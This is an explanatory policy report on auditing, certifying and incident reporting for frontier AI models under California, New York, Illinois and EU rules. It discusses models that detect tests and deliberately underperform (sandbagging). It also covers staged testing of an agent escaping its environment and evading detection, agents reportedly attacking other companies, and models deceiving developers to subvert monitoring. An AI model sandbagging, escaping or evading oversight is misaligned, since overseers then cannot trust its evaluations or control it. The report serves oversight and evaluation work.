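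Developers might hire an auditor anyway because of lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit performed under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court may consider a good audit, but the audit does not prove that the developer was careful. It will be unclear how much weight an audit carries until a judge has to decide.

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, sets earlier deadlines than the laws do. SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for IVOs, while the order requires them by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 allows until 1 January 2029 to open the register, and the order moves this to 1 December 2027. Mondaq's summary gives both May and December 2027 for the register, but the May date applies only to the IVO criteria. The order does not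 change the date of the ban on unregistered auditors, so if the agency keeps to the order, auditors will have thirteen months in which they can register but do not yet have to.

### Regulatory markets

SB 813 draws on an idea called a regulatory market. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while an industry that regulates itself does not answer to voters. Their solution splits the work:

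1. The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to secure those outcomes.
3. It requires every company in the market to buy the services of one of them.
4. The private regulators devise their own methods and compete for clients.
5. The government checks the results and revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

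Private regulators would have a commercial reason to improve their tests. One that found a cheaper way to detect a dangerous model could win clients with it, whereas a government department might take years to change a rule. But companies choosing their own regulator may prefer a lenient one, so the scheme relies on the government being able to tell when a private regulator is failing.

This is feasible for road accidents, because they happen often enough to count. It is much harder for catastrophes. Suppose the government allowed each verifier's clients a combined risk of one catastrophe in a thousand years, and a lax verifier let the risk rise to one in a hundred years. That verifier would still have a 0.99^10, or about 90%, chance of going ten years without a catastrophe among its clients. For risks like these, the government would have to judge verifiers by their test methods, their access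 and the warning signs they caught, so it would need much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

Early versions of SB 813 were closer to this model than the final one. They let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and rewarded developers whose products passed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described the reward as civil immunity for harm that a certified product caused. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records the bill's versions, describes it as a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person would have had to rebut. Legislators removed the certificates and the legal protection. They also dropped a later plan for a state commission that would have written minimum and advanced safety standards. The bill keeps only the regulatory market's credential for verifiers.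 It sets no outcome that verifiers must secure and doesn't require anyone to hire one.

The caution about legal protection seems justified because early certifiers would have used immature tests, and a family suing over a death might have had to show that both the developer and its certifier were wrong.

### California's proposal for compulsory verification

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a state report of 18 November 2026, recommends restoring much of what legislators took out. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four experts, including Hadfield. None of its recommendations is law.

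California would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Verifiers would need a state licence, which they could lose if they lacked independence or technical skill. They would give the state their unredacted findings. In Illinois, by contrast, officials receive the same redacted report as the public, according to National Law Review. Unredacted access may be one of the most useful changes in the California report, because officials can do little about a weakness in a developer's security if they aren't allowed to read about it.

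According to CalMatters, the report also recommends that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers, whereas Hadfield and Clark's scheme lets companies choose. Assigned verifiers would have less reason to be lenient, because they would not need to please their clients, but they would also have less reason to compete on price or invent better tests. Giving up some competition seems sensible where one lenient verdict could contribute to a disaster. The state could still reward better methods by assigning more work to the verifiers that develop them.

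Legislators can introduce bills based on the report from 7 December. They would have to decide what the baseline standards contain, which is the hardest part and the one the Illinois law covers in the least detail.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Some developers have offered to accept outside scrutiny before any law requires it. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

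Permanent access could reveal things that an annual audit misses. Newsom's executive order refers to AI agents hacking other companies, sometimes "undetected for months". By the time an annual auditor arrived, the logs might be gone and the staff might have moved to other projects. An embedded evaluator could ask about an odd result the same afternoon. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at each US nuclear power plant. Those inspectors, however, work for a public authority with legal powers, and the commission limits their time at one site to keep them from growing too close to the operator. An AI evaluator who is present by invitation has no such powers or time limit unless the contract provides them.

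The terms of access therefore matter more than whether the evaluator works in the developer's offices. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking that evaluators have full editorial control over their findings and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also asked developers to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. Having several groups would make it harder for a developer to suppress an unwelcome finding by replacing whoever made it.

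The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, engage an external auditor and set up a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment rather than the penalty and court order it would risk under the Illinois law.

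### Overlapping audits

A large developer could soon face most of these arrangements at once.

| Arrangement | Who must be audited | By whom | Against what | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody; organisations apply voluntarily | A certification body | The standard's requirements for management | Available now |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody; large developers must follow their frameworks | No outside auditor required | The developer's own framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
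| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody; large developers must follow their frameworks | No outside auditor required | The developer's own framework | Enacted; 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, annually | An independent expert third party | The law, including the duty to follow the framework | Enacted; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | Nobody | Registered auditors; IVO status is optional | State law and recognised standards | Enacted; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
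| California's November report | Developers of powerful models | Licensed verifiers | Standards set by the state | Proposal; no date |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Outside evaluators working in the company | Terms agreed with the company | Promised in September 2026 |
| White House accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | An external auditor | The company's internal controls | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

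Virginia has told a legislative commission to study a licence for AI auditors, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association of software companies, objects to the fragmentation caused by separate state rules. A developer offers the same model in every state. If each state required its own auditor and report format, the developer would pay several times for much the same examination, and the few people qualified to do it would spend their time rewriting reports.

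An audit done under one standard can count under another. SB 813 tells the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to accept earlier work that meets its requirements. Mondaq mentions SOC 2, a common audit of how service companies protect data, and audits under ISO/IEC 42001 or the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST. None would count automatically, because someone would have to compare the old audit with the new requirements and fill the gaps.

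For security, record-keeping and staff responsibilities, those gaps may be small. They will be large for catastrophic risk, because neither an ISO 42001 certificate nor a SOC 2 report shows whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Reuse also requires cooperation between states, because California cannot oblige Illinois to accept an audit. The three states already share a compute threshold and have similar framework duties, so a common audit format is realistic. A federal standard could go further, and the Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Until Congress passes something like it, the cost of duplicate audits is a good reason for states to coordinate. It is a weak reason to leave developers unaudited, because only Illinois currently has an audit duty that another state could duplicate.

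## How much does a certificate or audit prove?

An audit can be no more informative than the tests and checks behind it, and this will still be true when Illinois requires audits and California registers auditors. No practical number of tests can rule out a very rare failure. The system may behave differently during tests than in use, or change afterwards. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work also has a reason to be less thorough.

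### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. Its failure rate is probably low, and simple arithmetic gives an upper limit.

Let p be the probability that the chatbot fails on a single request. If the requests are independent trials, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator needs to know how large p could be before a clean record became too unlikely to believe. By convention, "too unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the limit is the value of p at which

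(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails less than once in 100 requests. The evaluator would need about 30,000 clean trials to show that the chatbot fails less than once in 10,000 requests, and about three million to show that it fails less than once in a million. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

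Even at 95% confidence, a system can pass by luck. If twenty developers each submitted a chatbot that fails on average once in 100 requests, about one of the chatbots would get through all 300 test requests without a failure. A low failure rate can also mean many failures in total. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses will fail about 100 times a day if people use it a million times a day.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. Self-driving cars will eventually kill someone, and estimating their death rate to within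 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test for those.

Similarly, Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that public sets of harmful prompts are large enough to certify models against common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. One well-known set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers to one in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and a model that does so half as often would pass them all about 77% of the time, so a perfect score does little to show which of the two was tested.

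For rare harms, one failure is much stronger evidence than a clean record. Kaur compares the two for a 520-prompt test used to distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. At a rate of 1 in 100, a clean record provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. At 1 in 10,000, a single harmful answer provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean record. A regulator reading an audit of catastrophic risks should therefore look first at the failures, even if there are few.

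### Attackers do not choose prompts at random

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to a single trial than to 300. Asking each question once is also unreliable, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict from a single answer by one small model matched the majority verdict from 20 answers only 92.5% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) used 100 answers for each combination of prompt, model and setting. Failures that were hard to detect after a few attempts became clear after more, and about 5.5% of answers failed even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

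Malicious users are a more serious problem. Suppose only one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. Testers who tried 30,000 random prompts would have a 97% chance of finding none that do, and they would be correct to report a very low failure rate. But an attacker searches for a prompt that works, uses it every time and perhaps publishes it. From then on, the failure rate in the test is a poor measure of the danger.

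Conditions also change without anyone attacking the system. Millions of miles in dry weather don't show that a car can handle snow, and more dry miles would only tighten the statistical limit for dry weather.

### Getting more from fewer tests

The best way to test for very rare failures is to test the steps that lead to them. Suppose an AI agent could cause a disaster only by escaping its test environment, breaking into an outside computer and then avoiding detection. Evaluators can test each step separately, setting up the later ones as if the earlier ones had succeeded. If each step succeeds less than once in 100 attempts, all three succeed less than once in a million. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take about 1,200 trials with no successes, divided among the three steps, compared with three million trials of the whole sequence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops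 this kind of test for AI agents. The test can miss a disaster that an agent could reach by a route nobody thought of.

Skilled attackers working for the evaluator can also replace many routine prompts. Kaur gives the example of a team that would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign by that team provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would for a harm that occurs once in 1,000. The strength of the evidence depends on the difference between the two success rates, so a team that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides none. Evaluators should therefore first try their methods on models whose weaknesses they already know.

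Proving part of an ordinary program correct also reduces the testing it needs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate below one in a billion by testing alone takes three billion runs without a failure. If mathematical proof covers all but a millionth of the cases, about 3,000 such runs on the remainder are enough. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a whole large language model. But an engineer can put a small program, simple enough to prove correct, between the model and the equipment it controls. That program could, for example, limit how many electrical transformers the model may disconnect in an hour.

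Some safety engineers think Kalra and Paddock overstated the problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, one contributor points out that nobody would build an autonomous car without taking many precautions. Test miles should add to the confidence those precautions justify, so fewer miles may be needed. This argument is sound for brakes and steering, which engineers design to known specifications, but it is less helpful for a language model, because its developers do not design most of its abilities and may not know about some of them.

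### When the system changes after the test

The statistics apply only to the system that the evaluator tested. After the test, developers may update the model, rewrite its standing instructions or adjust its filters, and customers may connect it to email accounts, databases and machinery. A model that could only describe a cyberattack during the test may be able to carry one out once it has network access, even without retraining.

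Repeating the whole certification after every change would be slow, and it would discourage companies from fixing faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, lets manufacturers obtain approval for some future changes in advance. Congress wrote the arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on its use for AI two years later. For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, it could work like this:

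1. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from two more types of scanner. They must stay within the device's intended use.
2. It writes a protocol for making them. The protocol covers which data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests each new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform hospitals.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
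4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
5. The manufacturer follows the protocol for each update and keeps the results. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.
6. A significant change that the plan does not cover, such as using the software to look for tumours, needs a new application.

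The manufacturer sets the pass marks before it knows the results, so it cannot quietly lower the standard if an update misses more bleeds than the old version. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes that a provider described in its first assessment, but the FDA asks for a more detailed procedure for testing those changes.

A change control plan suits brain-scan software because it has one job and doctors can check its answers. A general-purpose model has no such defined job, but its developer could still commit to repeating particular tests after certain events, such as extensive further training or a new connection to outside tools. Customers make some of those connections themselves, so the certificate would have to specify which tools it covers. The continuing outside tests that the Governor of California proposed in November would also help, if the later ones are as demanding as those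 before release.

### When the test does not show what the system can do

A change control plan cannot correct a test that underestimated the model from the start. Evaluators have limited time and may give a model no tools and only one attempt at a difficult task, while a patient user can give it a hundred attempts. If the model succeeds on 3% of attempts, the evaluator will probably record a failure, but the user has about a 95% chance of at least one success. A report that a model "could not" do something should therefore state how hard the evaluators tried to get it to succeed.

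Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Recognising a test does not necessarily mean gaming it, however. Kaur also explains that larger tests do not help much because 10,000 clean answers may all reflect a single decision to behave well.

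Car regulators have faced a cruder version of this problem. In 2015, US authorities announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to compare test results with samples of real use, while protecting users' privacy, and to build tests from realistic tasks instead of obvious test questions.

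More intrusive methods can sometimes reveal hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some of the honest models, which led to false alarms. An outside evaluator can use this method only if the developer allows it to retrain the model. An auditor who can only send questions and read answers should draw more cautious conclusions.

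### What happened when auditors stopped working for their clients

Better tests do not help if the auditor has a reason to report good results regardless. The clearest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator.

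The sample consisted of 473 factories. In the group that kept the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Their reports showed only 7% of factories breaking the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. For the other group, the researchers changed the auditors' working conditions:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
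- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover honest measurement.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditors.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution, evidently because honest reports gave owners a reason to clean up. The average reduction was about 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

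The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI risk, because a second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney again, while two capable evaluators may honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change what they report.

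### Breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

The French company PIP made breast implants that hundreds of thousands of women received. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice, and it never tested the implants or examined the business records that might have shown which silicone PIP was buying. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits or test the products, although they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU's current rules for medical devices require surprise audits at least once every five years.

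PIP deceived an outside certifier, whereas for the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator relied on the manufacturer's own staff to carry out many of the checks. The aircraft's flight-control software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made this software considerably more powerful during development, and some of the officials who needed to know about the change were not told. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. In 2020, the transport committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Boeing had withheld crucial information, and that Boeing employees acting for the regulator had in several cases failed to pass on what they knew.

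Regulators have to delegate some checks to manufacturers, because manufacturers often understand their products best. But regulators can keep the right to examine the product itself and to inspect it without notice. For AI, this would mean an auditor could test the model in use, rather than a copy the developer had prepared for the visit, and read the developer's internal records.

### New York's audits of hiring software

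An independent auditor achieves little if companies can avoid the audit. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group with the rate for the group it selects most often. The law sets no minimum score, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

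Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants under the New York rule, which is the source of the "null compliance" that Bommasani and colleagues describe. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the rule, because the employer might not use the tools the rule covers, or might have decided that they influence its decisions too little to count.

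The city was not checking closely either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

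The frontier-model laws should be harder to avoid in this way, because it is easier for an authority to find out how much computing power a company used than how strongly software influenced a hiring manager. But the authority still has to investigate companies itself. Waiting for complaints seems especially unsuitable for catastrophic risk, since the public would rarely know that a developer had skipped a test.

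### Who pays AI evaluators

Most outside evaluators of AI models work under contract to the developers they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit evaluator, described "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies when he spoke at a California Senate hearing. Neither remark shows that anyone falsified a result, but an evaluator can yield to this pressure in less obvious ways, by choosing milder wording or by not asking for another week of tests.

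Even an evaluator that takes no fee may depend on the developer. METR investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The free access is not evidence of bias, and without it the inquiry might have been smaller or slower, but it meant that METR relied on the company under investigation for an expensive tool. METR also analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This creates a separate technical risk, because a related model may overlook the same kinds of misconduct. A second analysis with another company's model, or by people reading a sample of the records, would reduce that risk.

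The shortage of qualified assessors makes independence harder to achieve. A thorough evaluation may need specialists in cybersecurity, privacy, mental health and physical safety, and many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The EU has recruited 60 independent experts for a scientific panel that advises officials, but they are too few to audit every large developer continuously.

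Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the present arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. She also wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality. Publishing some methods could help developers prepare for the next test, so evaluators might do better to share those only with one another and regulators.

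California's proposal that the state assign auditors would adopt one part of the Gujarat reform. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the auditors would turn the state's standards into test procedures themselves, which leaves some room for lenient tests. The November recommendations also include a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, which suggests that developers would still pay for their own audits. Even if developers couldn't choose their auditors, they could still put pressure on them by disputing the bill or the number of hours. Paying auditors from a common fund would remove that influence, and spot checks would give auditors a reason to be thorough. For instance, the state could have a second team repeat a tenth of the tests without telling the first team which ones. Because there are so few specialists, a purely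 random draw might send a cybersecurity team to assess a biological risk, so it would be better to draw at random from the teams qualified for each subject.

Making audits compulsory has a drawback too. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations often do the minimum when they go through an assessment only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to bring about deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that voluntary testing becomes a performance to reassure the public. Her worry seems more pressing for catastrophic risks, because the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. O'Shaughnessy's point is a reason to let auditors follow up unexpected findings instead of giving them a fixed checklist.

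### What a certificate can support

The wording of a certificate determines how much a reader can conclude from it. No test can show that "this model is safe". A defensible certificate might state that a named version, without internet access, gave no harmful answers to 3,000 independently chosen questions of a specified kind, and that the failure rate on such questions is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. It should also say how hard the evaluators tried to get around the safeguards, which changes would invalidate it, who paid for the work and whether anyone repeated it. Kaur points out that a developer can calculate before a test what claim a result with no failures would support, so there is little excuse for choosing the claim afterwards.

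A certificate of this kind can support an ordinary purchase. A hospital could use it to choose between two programs for reading scans, and a grid operator could use it to decide that a program is ready for a limited trial with engineers standing by. An audit of a developer's procedures can show that the company ran the tests it promised and that senior staff saw the results before release.

Neither a certificate nor an audit can prove that a catastrophe will not happen, that a determined attacker will fail, or that the next version will behave like the last. A government that abandoned monitoring or emergency plans because of one would be judging the risk of rare failures from evidence about common ones. Judges will face a similar problem when a developer uses an audit in its defence under SB 813. The audit is good evidence that the developer took care if the harm came from a fault that the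 auditor tested for thoroughly, but it is almost no help in judging whether it was reasonable to add a tool a month later that caused harm.

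## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

No audit can rule out a harmful failure, so governments also require companies to tell them when one happens. In early December 2026, two main reporting duties are in force in the EU and the United States. California's covers developers of frontier models, and the EU's covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and an EU duty for high-risk systems takes effect later. Deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but the definition of an incident often matters more than the deadline. For example, under all three state laws, a developer need not report the theft of a frontier model unless it leads to death or injury.

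### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
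- serious harm to property or the environment.

A serious incident need not involve physical or mental injury, so a recruitment program that unlawfully rejects women could cause one. Near misses are not included, because the harm must have happened.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

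- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or for a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for anything else.

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. A company that only uses the system must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

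The words "serious and irreversible" could exclude many incidents. Suppose the transformer program described earlier wrongly cuts off a city's electricity and engineers restore it after six hours. The blackout is serious but arguably not irreversible, so the provider might have to report it only if it also killed or badly injured someone or seriously damaged property. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, however, reads the word "indirectly" broadly. If a program misinterprets a scan and a doctor chooses the wrong treatment by relying on that interpretation, the resulting harm counts.

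Article 73 will have little practical effect until the first high-risk rules start in December 2027. Medical devices already have their own reporting system, so their manufacturers will report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

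Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article gives no number of days, but developers that sign the Code of Practice commit to specific deadlines for a first report:

| Event | Deadline after learning of the model's involvement |
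|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day category is the most significant addition, because it covers a stolen model before anyone uses it to cause harm. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still report serious incidents, but could argue about how long "undue delay" is.

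### California's four triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". Four kinds of event qualify, and all of them except deception by a model must involve harm.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), modifies them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
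| A catastrophic risk materialises | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it |

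A catastrophic risk must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information available publicly elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

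The same statute defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly in its whistleblower chapter, where a theft of weights counts even if it causes only property damage. The difference seems hard to justify, since the law protects certain employees whose job covers a risk that their employer does not have to report when it happens.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, the 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet the statute's definition of an incident, so if thieves copied a model's weights and were about to use them in an attack, the developer would not have to warn anyone until the attack injured somebody.

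The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend it later. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review reports from developers. It may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year.

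Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the fine for not reporting applies only to large ones. A smaller company that trained a frontier model could therefore hide an incident without risking that fine.

### Confidential summaries of internal risk

Large developers send California quarterly summaries of internal risk whether or not an incident has occurred. These may cover unreleased models and the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The state's Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

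The summaries could alert officials to a problem before it hurts anyone, but the statute prescribes no tests or minimum level of detail. Developers may also replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing.

New York will be stricter about timing, because any other schedule needs its new regulator's agreement. The regulator wants each summary within 30 days of the quarter's end, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. New York's statute also explicitly lets the regulator share the summaries with other government bodies, while California's sharing clause mentions only incident reports and whistleblowers' reports.

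### Faster deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois use the same four triggers as California, with the same requirements for death or injury, but differ from California mainly in their deadlines. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, even if its investigation is unfinished. Illinois also allows 72 hours from a reasonable belief. Both states have a 24-hour rule for imminent danger like California's, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that in New York the 24-hour warning does not replace the 72-hour report.

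New York Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed adopting California's 15-day deadline and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders won back the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" test before she signed the bill in December 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

According to Mondaq, the version of New York's law that Hochul signed in December 2025 covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Examples included unauthorised access to a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request. An amendment she signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's narrower definition and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York will therefore hear sooner about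 a much smaller set of events. For catastrophic risk this looks like a bad exchange, because a report two weeks after a harmless escape would be more useful than no report.

New York's regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. On 10 November 2026, it opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January. They have to name their main owners and three contacts, so DIGIT should know whom to call in an emergency. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day.

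In Illinois, developers report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded final passage, postpones the framework and audit requirements to 2028 but sets no later date for incident reports, so developers should be ready to report from January 2027.

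The reporting duties compare as follows:

| Regime and status | Trigger | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems; enacted, from December 2027 | The four harms in the AI Act | Provider to national market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Set by national law; €15 million or 3% of turnover for lacking a reporting procedure |
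| EU, models with systemic risk; in force | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Developer to the AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | As above | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California; in force | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger, to a suitable authority | Exempt from public records law | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
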